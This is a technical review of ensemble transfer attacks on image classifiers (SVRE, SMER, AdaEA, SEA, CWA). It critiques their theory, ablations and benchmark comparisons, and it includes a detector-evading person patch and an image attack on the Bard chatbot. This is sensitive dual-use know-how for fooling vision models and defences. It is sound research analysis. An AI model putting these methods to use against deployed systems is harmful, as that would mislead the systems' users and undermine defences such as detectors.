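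The untargeted comparisons on defended victims are less reliable. The figures for logit fusion and SVRE match those of Xiong and colleagues after rounding, even though the two papers give different settings for gradient smoothing, so Tang and colleagues probably reused the published numbers. Against a defence that reduces the image's colour depth, SMER beat SVRE by almost 40 points with MI-FGSM. AdaEA also beat SVRE by 26 points against this defence, although it did much worse than SVRE on adversarially trained models. A difference in how the two teams set up the defence could explain both gaps.

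*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* provides an independent comparison on four fixed convolutional surrogates, with eight victims:

| Attack | Success with MI-FGSM | Success with TIM | Minutes per 1,000 pictures, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit fusion | 45.2 | 57.9 | 5.4 |
| SVRE | 56.4 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| SMER | 56.0 | 71.5 | 100.3 |

Here SVRE and SMER perform almost equally well, although only SVRE has the variance correction. Their gain over logit fusion probably comes from the long inner loop they share, which attacks one surrogate at a time before updating the real image. SMER is slower partly because it needs the output of every surrogate at each inner step to compute the reward.

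### Drawing a few surrogates from many

The selective ensemble attack (SEA), which *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* introduced in May 2025, is a compromise between fusing everything and using one surrogate at a time. At each step it draws $m$ surrogates at random from a collection of $s$, averages their logits and takes an ordinary step. In training terms, this is mini-batch descent. Computing the gradients costs the same as attacking $m$ fixed surrogates, but over $T$ steps the attack uses on average

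$$s\Big(1-\Big(1-\frac ms\Big)^T\Big)$$

different ones. With four out of 20 and ten steps, that is about 18.

The surrogate collection contained 20 convolutional networks, and the victims were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. MI-FGSM succeeded 72.6% of the time with four fixed surrogates, 88.4% with four chosen at random at each step (SEA), and 93.2% with all 20 at every step. SEA achieved about three quarters of the gain from using all 20 surrogates while using a fifth of the gradients. It raised success by 22.6 points on the transformer ViT-B and 26.6 points on the transformer Swin-B. Averaged over eight base attacks, its gain over fixed surrogates was 8.5 points.

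SEA also beat the more elaborate attacks that used four fixed surrogates. With MI-FGSM, SEA reached 88.4% in 5.9 minutes, compared with 79.8% in 36.8 minutes for SVRE and 80.4% in 92.9 minutes for SMER. All three used the same number of surrogates per step, but SEA drew them from 20 networks while the others had only four. SEA therefore has a practical advantage for anyone who can download 20 networks, but the comparison doesn't show that random selection is better than SVRE or SMER when the collection is the same.

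A test with only four surrogates in total separates the effect of sampling from that of having more networks. The table gives average success rates in per cent. DI is the base attack with random resizing.

| Surrogates used at each step | MI-FGSM | TIM | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 45.2 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| Three at random | 45.2 | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Two at random | 44.4 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| The same three throughout | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.4 |

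Choosing surrogates at random for each step does not beat attacking all four together. With MI-FGSM and TIM, using two random surrogates per step works almost as well and needs half as many gradients, but with DI it does 6.1 points worse. DI's random resizing already adds noise to each gradient, which may make averaging over all the surrogates more important.

The paper attributes SEA's success to greater diversity between steps, which it measures by gradient similarity. But replacing three fixed surrogates with three drawn at random from four lowered the similarity between consecutive steps only from 0.0023 to 0.0022, which is little support for that explanation. The number of different surrogates is a simpler explanation. When SEA drew two surrogates per step from a collection of 20, its success rate rose from 83.5% to 85.5% if it reused none until it had used them all. Over ten steps,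 this increases the expected number of different surrogates from 13 to 20 (derived here). Choosing the surrogates by optimisation instead of at random gave 83.0%.

SEA kept improving as the collection grew from four networks to 40, though more slowly after 20. It also raised the success rate against two commercial models that accept pictures, from 40% to 52% on Qwen and from 39% to 50% on ChatGLM. Each test used only 100 pictures, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

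Random selection combines less well with SVRE and SMER when the collection of surrogates is small. Using two random surrogates per outer step instead of all four lowered SVRE's success rate with MI-FGSM from 56.4% to 48.5% and SMER's from 56.0% to 45.7%, far more than the 0.8-point drop under logit fusion. Both attacks run four inner steps per surrogate, so halving the surrogates would also halve the inner steps from 16 to eight. Keeping 16 inner steps with two surrogates would show whether the drop comes from the shorter loop or from having fewer surrogates.

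## What is a common weakness, and how does an attack look for one?

A common weakness is a perturbed picture that comes close to the best possible attack on every surrogate and lies where their losses change slowly. The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) searches for one by using the surrogates one at a time and scaling each gradient to the same length. In its main test, CWA fooled adversarially trained victims twice as often as MI-FGSM with logit fusion, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when none of the surrogates was adversarially trained. The theory behind CWA does little to explain this pattern, and the gradient scaling is a more likely cause, although no ablation in the paper isolates it.

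### Flatness and distance

CWA comes from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which Chen and colleagues (not the AdaEA team) presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. They treat the attack as lowering a loss, so $L_i$ here is classifier $i$'s negative cross-entropy for the correct label. Let $p_i$, the classifier's optimum, be the local minimum of $L_i$ nearest to the current picture $x$. Let $H_i$ be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives, which has large entries where the loss curves sharply. The first derivatives are zero at a minimum, so a second-order approximation of the average loss over all classifiers is

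$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_i(x)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L_i(p_i)+\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss at each classifier's own optimum. The team does not optimize it, citing proofs that the local minima of neural networks are about as good as the global one. Those proofs concern a network's weights during training, not the pixels of an image, so this term may matter too.

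The second term is the added loss from using one picture against every classifier instead of the best picture for each. For a single pixel, it is $\tfrac12 hd^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and $d$ is the distance to the optimum. Halving the curvature halves the added loss, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

The first theorem separates the two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\big]$$

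The Frobenius norm $\lVert H_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it bounds the curvature in any direction. The theorem's bound follows directly for a single classifier. For several, the theorem assumes zero covariance between $\lVert H_i\rVert_F$ and the distance $\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2$ to split the average of a product into a product of averages. Strictly, the split requires the covariance between $\lVert H_i\rVert_F$ and the squared distance to be zero or negative, which independence would guarantee (derived here).

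It is doubtful that curvature and distance are independent, because the approximation links them. With a single pixel, curvature $h$ and distance $d$ to the optimum give a gradient of $g=hd$ at $x$, so the quadratic term $\tfrac12hd^2$ equals $g^2/2h$. If the gradient stays at 1 while the curvature falls from 1 to 0.5, the distance grows from 1 to 2 and the quadratic term rises from 0.5 to 1 (derived here). A flatter loss therefore helps only if the optima do not move away as it flattens.

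The approximation also poorly fits ResNets, which make up most of the surrogates in the main test. A ResNet's logits are piecewise linear in the pixels, and negative cross-entropy is a concave function of the logits. The loss is therefore concave within each linear piece and has no bowl-shaped minimum there (derived here). An attack can usually keep lowering the loss until it reaches the limit on pixel changes, where the gradient need not be zero.

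### From distance to gradients

An attacker cannot easily measure the distance to each surrogate's optimum, so the second theorem replaces distances with gradients. If $g_i$ is surrogate $i$'s gradient at $x$, the approximation gives $x-p_i=H_i^{-1}g_i$. Each squared distance is then at most $M\lVert g_i\rVert_2^2$, where $M$ is the largest value of $\lVert H_i^{-1}\rVert_F^2$. The squared lengths add up to

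$$\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert_2^2=\Big\lVert\sum_i g_i\Big\rVert_2^2-2\sum_i\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j$$

The proof assumes that $x$ minimises the surrogates' average loss, so that their gradients sum to zero. The first term on the right disappears, which leaves

$$\frac1K\sum_i\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\;\le\;-\frac{2M}{K}\sum_i\sum_{j<i}g_i\cdot g_j$$

Chen and colleagues conclude that an attack should maximize these dot products, which they take to mean that the gradients should point the same way.

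But when the gradients sum to zero, their pairwise dot products sum to $-\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert_2^2$, which is negative unless every gradient is zero. With two surrogates, the gradients are always equal and opposite. So at the point the theorem describes, raising the sum means shortening the gradients, and their directions matter only because the gradients must cancel (derived here).

The inequality can fail at other points. In the next table, a picture has two pixels. One surrogate's loss is half the squared distance from the picture to (0, 0), and the other's is half the squared distance to (2, 0). The average loss is lowest at (1, 0) (derived here).

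| Picture | Cosine of the gradients | Dot product | Theorem's upper bound | Actual mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0.8 | 8 | −16 | 10 |

As the picture moves away from both optima, the gradients become more alike, and the supposed upper bound on the distance becomes negative.

A ten-step attack may never reach a point where the gradients sum to zero. A much longer attack might not either, because the best permitted picture usually lies at the perturbation limit, where the gradients still point towards lower losses outside it. Without the assumption that the gradients sum to zero, the bound goes back to $M/K$ times the sum of their squared lengths, and the angles between them no longer affect it. Aligned gradients can still be useful, since one step then lowers every surrogate's loss, but the theorem does not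 show that they bring the optima closer.

Flattening the losses tightens the first theorem's bound but loosens the second's, because it makes $H_i$ smaller and its inverse larger, which increases $M$ (derived here).

An appendix addresses whether closeness among the surrogates' optima carries over to the victims. It assumes that all the optima are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, and compares their variance around two pictures using an F-test for unequal variances. With six surrogates, one variance would have to be about five times the other to be significant at the 5% level (derived here). Surrogates from the same family are not independent draws, so the real evidence would be weaker.

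### The steps of the attack

The full attack, MI-CWA, repeats three steps ten times:

1. It makes a copy of the current picture $x_t$ and moves the copy slightly backwards, so that the attack gets worse. The gradient comes from the fused logits $\bar z$:

$$x^{0}=\mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t+r\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\bar z(x_t),y)\big)\big\}$$

2. It visits each surrogate once. It divides the surrogate's gradient by its length, adds the result to an inner running total and moves the copy:

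$$\hat m\leftarrow\mu\hat m+\frac{\nabla_x L_k(x^{k-1})}{\lVert\nabla_x L_k(x^{k-1})\rVert_2},\qquad x^{k}=\mathrm{Clip}\big\{x^{k-1}-\beta\hat m\big\}$$

3. It adds the copy's total movement to an outer running total and moves the real picture along the sign of that total:

$$m\leftarrow\mu m+(x^{K}-x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big\}$$

The backward step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding flat minima. If the attack's loss rises steeply around the current picture, the backward step leads to a much worse picture. Computing the next gradients there favours pictures for which nearby pictures also work as attacks. The team tests this half alone as MI-SAM, which uses fused logits for both the backward and the forward step. The other half, which updates the picture using one surrogate at a time, is the cosine similarity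 encourager, or MI-CSE.

### Why successive steps favour aligned gradients

The argument for visiting surrogates in turn comes from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman's 2018 work on meta-learning. Leave out the normalisation and momentum, and suppose that the attack visits surrogate A and then surrogate B. A's step moves the copy by $-\beta g_A$, where B's gradient is approximately $g_B-\beta H_Bg_A$ (the Hessians here are those at the current picture). If B goes first, the roles are reversed. Averaged over both orders, the two steps together move the copy by

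$$-\beta\,(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\big(H_Bg_A+H_Ag_B\big)$$

The second bracket is the gradient of the dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$, so successive steps lower both losses and also, more weakly, raise the dot product. A simultaneous step on both surrogates only lowers the losses.

Suppose a picture has one pixel with value 3, the losses are $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac12(x-2)^2$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Successive steps end at 2.63 or 2.61, depending on the order, and at 2.62 on average. A simultaneous step ends at 2.60. On average, successive steps leave the pixel 0.02 farther from both optima than a simultaneous step does, because the gradients get longer in that direction and their dot product grows (derived here).

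Dividing each gradient by its length removes this incentive, so the second-order part raises the cosine similarity instead. The normalisation was added because the surrogates' gradients differed too much in scale for the method to work with the backward step.

The proof for the normalised version requires a very small $\beta$ and averages over all orders of the surrogates, but the pseudocode visits them in a fixed order and the experiments set $\beta$ to 50. A gradient of length 1 spread over 150,528 colour values has a root mean square entry of about 0.0026, so the first inner step would change a typical value by 33/255 before clipping, about twice the perturbation limit. Every value whose gradient entry is at least about half the root mean square reaches the limit in that step (derived here). The approximation behind the alignment argument is unlikely to hold over such large changes. The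 inner loop computes gradients on heavily altered copies of the image, much like the exploratory loop in SVRE.

Chen and colleagues measured slightly better gradient alignment with MI-CWA than with MI-FGSM. The average similarity between surrogate and victim gradients was 0.032 for MI-CWA and 0.024 for MI-FGSM. Among the surrogates, it was 0.193 and 0.185, respectively. These higher figures would make sense if the average includes each surrogate's similarity of 1 to itself. Without those pairs, the averages would be 0.032 and 0.022, close to the victim figures. By comparison, six gradients of equal length that summed to zero would have an average similarity of −0.2, so the attack probably does not stop near the point that the second theorem assumes (derived here).

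The team also plotted the losses of four adversarially trained networks around the finished adversarial images. Starting from each image, it ran I-FGSM directly on the network to find an optimum, then traced the loss along the line from the image to that optimum. With MI-CWA, the curves were flatter and the optima were closer to the images. The theory predicts this, but any attack that fools these networks better would also end up closer to their optima, so the plots cannot show that closeness caused the transfer.

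### How well it transfers

The six surrogates in the main experiment were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer called XCiT-S12. Each attack ran for ten iterations on the 1,000 pictures from the NIPS 2017 contest, with the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. The 31 victims were 16 ordinary networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven with other defences. The baseline attacks averaged logits. The table gives average transfer success rates in per cent and the number of gradients each attack computes per surrogate.

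| Attack | 16 ordinary victims | 8 adversarially trained victims | 7 other defences | Gradients per surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 82.1 | 37.2 | 87.2 | 10 |
| SVRE | 88.6 | 43.4 | 94.6 | 30 |
| MI-SAM (backward step only) | 88.2 | 43.4 | 93.8 | 20 |
| MI-CSE (surrogate visits only) | 96.1 | 74.7 | 96.6 | 10 |
| MI-CWA (both) | 96.1 | 75.1 | 96.5 | 20 |

MI-CSE accounts for nearly all of the gain and needs no more gradients than plain MI-FGSM. The backward step doubles the number of gradients. It adds about six points when used alone with logit fusion, but almost nothing when added to MI-CSE. One likely reason is that the backward step moves each value by only about 1/255. The first inner step then moves a typical value much further, often to the limit, where clipping erases the backward step altogether (derived here).

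SVRE might have done better here with more inner steps. It used 30 gradients per surrogate, which corresponds to one inner step per surrogate in each iteration. Xiong and colleagues recommended four, which would take 90 gradients per surrogate (derived here).

The figures for the seven other defences are less informative than they look. Six of them protect a ResNet-50, and one of the surrogates is an ordinary ResNet-50. If both networks have the same weights, these six tests measure how well each defence blocks an attack on a known network. MI-FGSM alone succeeded more than 95% of the time against four of the six.

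Some of the rates for adversarially trained victims probably include ordinary mistakes, since Chen and colleagues do not describe removing pictures that a victim misclassifies without an attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 was wrong on 38.3% of the pictures after a single FGSM step with a limit of 4/255, and on 45.7% after MI-FGSM with a limit of 16/255. As in the 2024 comparison of fusion rules, such mistakes cannot explain the winner's lead.

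### When a surrogate resembles the victim

The largest gains were on two bigger XCiT transformers trained in the same way as the surrogate XCiT-S12. Success rose from 22.8% with MI-FGSM to 77.8% with MI-CWA on one, and from 19.8% to 71.7% on the other. On ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer, it rose from 59.2% to 89.6%. According to the team, the rest of the ensemble outweighs the one surrogate that resembles the victim in other attacks, while CWA uses that surrogate fully.

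A second experiment kept only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates. The table compares average success rates in per cent, first for MI-FGSM and then for MI-CWA.

| Victims | Six surrogates | Four ResNets only |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ordinary convolutional networks | 86.3 / 98.0 | 85.1 / 94.0 |
| 3 ordinary transformers | 63.8 / 87.7 | 58.3 / 53.1 |
| 8 adversarially trained networks | 37.2 / 75.1 | 34.8 / 36.7 |

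Without the two adversarially trained surrogates, CWA's gain on adversarially trained victims falls from 38 points to 2. On transformers, CWA then averages 5 points worse than the baseline, but it still gains 9 points on convolutional victims, which resemble the ResNets more closely. With a third set of surrogates, the four networks from Dong and colleagues' 2017 comparison, CWA also gains 2 points on the adversarially trained victims.

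These results support the team's account of which victims benefit. Adding the two extra surrogates raised logit fusion's success against adversarially trained victims by only 2.4 points, compared with 38.4 points for CWA. Because the second experiment removed both surrogates at once, it does not separate the effect of including a transformer from that of including an adversarially trained network.

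An attacker who expects an adversarially trained victim should therefore first include an adversarially trained surrogate. But including one is not enough if the fusion rule gives it almost no influence.

### Detectors and a chatbot

The same team used CWA with the Adam optimiser to make a single patch that stops detectors from finding people in any picture it covers. The surrogates were the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. The table gives mean average precision (lower means a stronger attack) on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs.

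| Patch made with | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Six unseen detectors | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 12.35 | 69.21 | 54.9 | 51.34 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 34.17 | 7.98 | 41.1 | 36.10 |
| Both, loss fusion | 8.08 | 19.21 | 37.4 | 31.48 |
| Both, CWA | 2.32 | 2.06 | 12.4 | 9.85 |

The paper's main comparison (9.85 against 31.48) includes the two surrogates. The difference is larger on the six unseen detectors alone (12.4 against 37.4).

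The loss-fusion patch looks much like the patch made on YOLOv5 alone, so Chen and colleagues suggest that it relies almost entirely on YOLOv5. Their figures don't fit that explanation well, because the loss-fusion patch reduced precision further on YOLOv3 than on YOLOv5, and it did worse against YOLOv5 than the YOLOv5 patch.

For each detector, CWA's patch also beat the patch made for that detector alone. Combining surrogates better does not by itself explain this, since a patch made only for YOLOv5 does not have to work on any other detector. The team attributes the result to CWA's patches also transferring better from the training pictures to the test pictures. Running CWA on one detector would show how much of the improvement comes from better optimisation and how much from the ensemble.

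In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with 100 pictures made using three image encoders. The attack pushed each picture's features away from those of the original. With a limit of 16/255, the base attack, SSA, which randomly changes a picture's frequency content, led to 4 wrong descriptions, 16 replies denying that Bard could see images and 2 refusals. Adding CWA raised these to 12, 27 and 4. The total nearly doubled, but only the wrong descriptions show that Bard misread the pictures.

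### Cost and ablations

MI-CWA took 1.8 seconds in the team's timing test, compared with 0.8 for MI-FGSM, 1.0 for MI-CSE and 3.0 for SVRE. Extra computing doesn't explain its success. Five iterations of MI-CWA, which take about as much computing as ten of MI-FGSM, beat MI-FGSM and two of its input-transforming variants at every iteration count tested for those methods, up to 50.

Adding components that need more computation did not help against adversarially trained victims. Combining CWA with VMI, which averages gradients from nearby pictures, took 210 gradients per surrogate and gave an average success rate of 74.5%, slightly below the 75.1% that MI-CWA reached with 20.

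An ablation without momentum tested the two halves on the same six surrogates. The baseline is then I-FGSM with logit fusion.

| Attack without momentum | 16 ordinary victims | 8 adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.8 | 29.8 |
| Backward step only | 84.1 | 36.5 |
| Surrogate visits only | 89.7 | 73.6 |
| Both | 85.2 | 76.5 |

Here, adding the backward step to the surrogate visits raises success against adversarially trained victims by about 3 points but lowers it against ordinary ones by 4 to 5. At a perturbation limit of 4/255 with momentum, MI-CSE alone beat the full attack on all 16 ordinary victims, averaging 61.7% against 59.1%, while MI-FGSM averaged 52.4%. The paper changed only the limit for that test, so the backward step was more than a quarter of the permitted change and may have been too large.

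Three further ablations varied the step sizes. As the inner step size $\beta$ grew, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. The team interprets the rise as the result of more emphasis on alignment, but a larger $\beta$ also moves the copy further from the current picture, which could help for other reasons. As the backward step shrank, the attack improved at first and then moved back towards MI-CSE, as expected.

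Success also fell sharply when the outer step size $\alpha$ was below about 2.5/255. The paper attributes this to the backward step being larger than the forward one, but the backward step is only about 1.1/255, so this cannot be right for most of the range. The backward step also moves only the copy. A simpler explanation is that small outer steps leave the picture short of the perturbation limit. With ten steps, a value needs steps of at least 1.6/255 to reach the limit, and larger ones if any step points the other way (derived here).

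### Could normalisation explain the gain?

CWA's inner loop computes each gradient from a single surrogate's loss and divides that gradient by its length, which undoes the effect of saturation. The adaptive-weighting studies did not include this per-surrogate normalisation as a control.

Saturation cannot explain the whole difference between CWA and the logit-fusion baseline, because logit fusion already applies the same saturation factor to every surrogate. Logit fusion does not correct for differences in how strongly each surrogate's logits respond to the pixels. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes in its input, so the two adversarially trained surrogates probably had much smaller gradients than the four ResNets.

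Suppose the ResNets' gradients are ten times as long as those of the two adversarially trained surrogates, and all six gradients are perpendicular to one another. The plain sum then has a similarity of only 0.05 to the gradient of either adversarially trained surrogate. Normalising the gradients before summing raises this to 0.41 (derived here). This would explain why adding those two surrogates helped logit fusion so little and CWA so much.

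The other attacks in the main experiment also suggest that normalising gradients helps. MI-SAM and SVRE used the same six surrogates without scaling each gradient to a common length, and both averaged 43.4% on adversarially trained victims, about 31 points below MI-CSE. SVRE is the more informative comparison because, like MI-CSE, it visits surrogates one at a time in an inner loop. But it differs from MI-CSE in other ways, including its variance correction and sign steps, so the 31-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

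Normalisation probably explains only part of the gain. When the surrogates were four ResNets, whose gradients should be closer in length, MI-CSE still raised the success rate on convolutional victims by 9 points. SVRE raised it by 8 points with the same surrogates, which suggests that much of this gain comes from exploring with single surrogates before updating the actual image.

None of the ablations separates these effects. They vary the step sizes and remove momentum or one half of the method, but every version that uses the surrogates one at a time also normalises their gradients. Chen and colleagues write that the unnormalised version "can achieve good results", but they give no figures.

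Two controls would settle most of the question. The first is MI-CSE without the division by length. The second is an ordinary MI-FGSM step along the sum of all six normalised gradients, computed at the same picture, which would take exactly as much computation as MI-CSE. If the second attack also reached about 75% on the adversarially trained victims, equal influence for every surrogate would be enough to explain the result, without successive steps or aligned gradients. If it stayed near 43%, the order of the steps would matter far more than the theory's weak points suggest.

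## How much do these choices matter when methods are compared on equal terms?

Most of the newer ways of combining surrogates make little difference in independent tests. In a February 2026 benchmark with four convolutional surrogates, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER all had success rates within one percentage point of a plain ensemble's on unseen transformers, while CWA's was 15 points lower. Using four surrogates instead of one raised the success rate on the same transformers by 32 points, and some stronger base attacks raised it by more than 50.

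### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together, using 1,000 images. They tested the attacks on four held-out transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five held-out defences. Two of the defences are an adversarially trained model and a randomised-smoothing model, which averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, clean the image before it is classified. The table gives average untargeted success rates in per cent.

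| Attack | Four surrogates | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 99.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| SVRE | 99.6 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| AdaEA | 99.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| SMER | 96.0 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| CWA | 96.8 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| MBA | 98.9 | 71.0 | 56.6 |

A success rate near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the first four attacks are practically tied on transformers. In the paper's averages over all 13 networks, AdaEA is 0.3 points ahead of the plain ensemble, while SVRE, CWA and SMER are behind it. The paper nevertheless concludes that equal weighting is suboptimal and that AdaEA, SVRE, CWA and SMER outperform it.

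MBA (More Bayesian Attack) is the only method that clearly outperforms the others. It changes the surrogates by fine-tuning a network and sampling many variants of its weights, then attacks those variants.

The benchmark does not show whether it is better to average logits, probabilities or losses. It cites the 2016 attack, which averaged probabilities, as the source of the plain ensemble, but does not specify which rule the tests used. If the tests averaged probabilities, the newer methods failed to beat a baseline that is probably weaker than logit fusion.

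CWA fooled ResNet-50 87.1% of the time and the other three surrogates almost always. It attacks the surrogates in a fixed order, and its large inner steps can overwrite earlier ones. If the benchmark put ResNet-50 first, this overwriting would explain the lower figure (derived here).

The success rates against defended models include many mistakes the models would have made without an attack. The benchmark counts every altered picture that the victim gets wrong and does not describe removing those it would have got wrong anyway. I-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, one of the weakest attacks in the benchmark, scored 39.7% against the adversarially trained model and 26.2% against the smoothing model. The plain ensemble reached only 43.4% and 31.4%. Attacks differ little on these two models partly because few of the counted mistakes are due to the attack.

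The same benchmark includes targeted attacks with 300 iterations, apparently on the same four surrogates:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 | Four transformers | All 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 99.7 | 40.4 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| SVRE | 9.2 | 50.2 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| AdaEA | 19.9 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

The plain ensemble has the highest overall average of the three only because it fools its own surrogates. SVRE does slightly better on the transformers, though both nearly always fail there. The plain ensemble also usually fails to fool VGG-16, as one would expect from a rule that neglects a resistant surrogate.

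SVRE and AdaEA fail even on most of their own surrogates, so these rows probably reflect unsuitable settings more than the methods' potential. AdaEA's score is a particular problem here because it favours a surrogate whose gradient leaves the others with a high loss, which is right for an untargeted attack but wrong for a targeted one. Its ratios also grow without limit as a surrogate's own loss approaches zero, so nearly all the weight can end up on one network (derived here). The paper does not specify whether the benchmark adapted the score.

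### Where the rankings disagree

The next table compares the benchmark's results with those of two papers that used these attacks as baselines for their own. It gives the gain over a plain ensemble with MI-FGSM, in percentage points, first on transformer victims and then on convolutional ones. It leaves out any paper's results for its own attack.

| Tested by | Surrogates | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
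| Wang and colleagues | 4 convolutional | −0.2 / not tested | −0.3 / not tested | +0.9 / not tested |
| Zou and colleagues | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | −2.2 / +5.2 | +5.0 / +4.6 | +9.1 / +8.0 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | −3.7 / +3.6 | +3.9 / +0.6 | own attack |

Much of the disagreement disappears when convolutional and transformer victims are considered separately. SVRE does no better than a plain ensemble on transformers in any row, but it gains on convolutional victims in both papers that include them. The benchmark has no unseen, undefended convolutional victim, the kind of network on which SVRE does best. CWA shows the same pattern. With only ResNets as surrogates, it gained 9 points on convolutional victims and lost 5 on transformers in the paper that introduced it.

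AdaEA's benchmark results are also consistent with those in its original paper, where it helped least when all the surrogates were of the same kind, as they are in the benchmark.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* is harder to reconcile with the benchmark. With four convolutional surrogates, it found that SVRE and SMER each gained about 11 points on average across eight victims. Only two of the eight were undefended convolutional networks, and those two alone would have had to gain about 45 points each to produce that average (derived here). The two studies used different networks and selected pictures differently, but neither difference obviously explains a gap this large.

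### An earlier benchmark

*BlackboxBench* (2023) tested logit fusion, loss fusion, CWA, AdaEA and an attack that uses one surrogate per iteration. The surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and the perturbation limit was 0.03, or about 7.7/255. Its most useful test for fusion combined these methods with SIA, a strong base attack that applies different random transformations to different parts of the picture. SIA with logit fusion, the simplest rule, reached 78.5%, the best of 98 pairings, while SIA with the more elaborate CWA reached 77.1%.

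Those averages cover 17 networks, including the five surrogates. If the attacks always fooled the surrogates, the average rates on the other 12 were 69.5% and 67.6% (derived here).

The team also repeated some of its tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per ImageNet class. The average scores barely changed, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Random image selection is therefore unlikely to explain why studies disagree, although filtering out images that a victim model already misclassifies can still change the scores.

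### How many gradients each attack computes

Two attacks with ten steps each can compute very different numbers of gradients. With four surrogates, plain fusion computes 4 × 10 = 40 gradients. CWA's backward step doubles that to (4 + 4) × 10 = 80, and SVRE at its recommended settings computes (4 + 16 × 2) × 10 = 360.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 4 | 40 |
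| CWA without the backward step | 4 | 40 |
| CWA | 8 | 80 |
| SVRE, one inner step per surrogate | 12 | 120 |
| SMER, four inner steps per surrogate | 16 | 160 |
| SVRE, four inner steps per surrogate | 36 | 360 |

In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, SVRE took 8.6 times as long as plain fusion, close to the ninefold increase in the number of gradients it computes. SMER took almost 19 times as long with only four times as many gradients, partly because computing its reward adds 640 evaluations over the whole attack. The gradient and evaluation counts were derived for this report.

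Giving every attack the same number of gradients can also be unfair, because the results depend on how each attack uses them. Plain fusion could use SVRE's 360 gradients for 90 steps, but *BlackboxBench* found that MI-FGSM and CWA both get worse after ten iterations. It attributes this to momentum that keeps accumulating old gradients. Using smaller steps for MI-FGSM and regularly resetting the momentum for CWA brought 50-iteration runs close to or above the ten-iteration results.

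Extra surrogates are a better use of the computation. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, plain logit fusion on 20 surrogates beat SVRE on four by 13 points and used 200 gradients, while SVRE needs 360 at its recommended settings. However, some attackers can obtain only four suitable networks, and loading 20 takes more memory.

### A stronger base attack

Many single-surrogate attacks now transfer far better than MI-FGSM, the default base attack in the 2026 benchmark. The table compares success on the benchmark's four transformers. DIM randomly resizes the image, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, and OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations.

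| Attack | Surrogates | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 22.8 |
| DIM | ResNet-50 | 40.5 |
| MI-FGSM, plain ensemble | Four convolutional networks | 54.4 |
| BSR | ResNet-50 | 77.1 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 94.8 |

In the benchmark, BSR and OPS with a single network beat every fusion method that uses four networks. This is partly because they compute gradients on several altered copies of the picture at each step, so the methods are not compared at the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation each attack needs. They also warn against directly comparing attacks from different categories, since an attacker can combine them.

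The main problem for fusion research is that gains measured with a weak base attack may not hold with a strong one. In the tests that introduced SVRE, its gain over logit fusion fell from 9.5 points with MI-FGSM to 1.3 points with the strongest base attack tested. A new fusion rule tested only with MI-FGSM may therefore add little to the attacks people would actually use.

The base attack also matters in the scaling study by Liu and colleagues. Averaged over three victims and two target labels, CWA's targeted success rate was 53% with MI-FGSM and 67% with SSA's random frequency changes.

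### Surrogates that resemble the victims

How closely the surrogates match the victims can change both the methods' scores and their ranking. *BlackboxBench* crafted images on each of 12 networks from four families and tested them on all the others. Images transferred well within a family, but the division between convolutional networks and transformers was a poor predictor of transfer between families. For example, images transferred well in both directions between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer. A surrogate set that looks diverse may therefore contain close substitutes for a victim of a different design.

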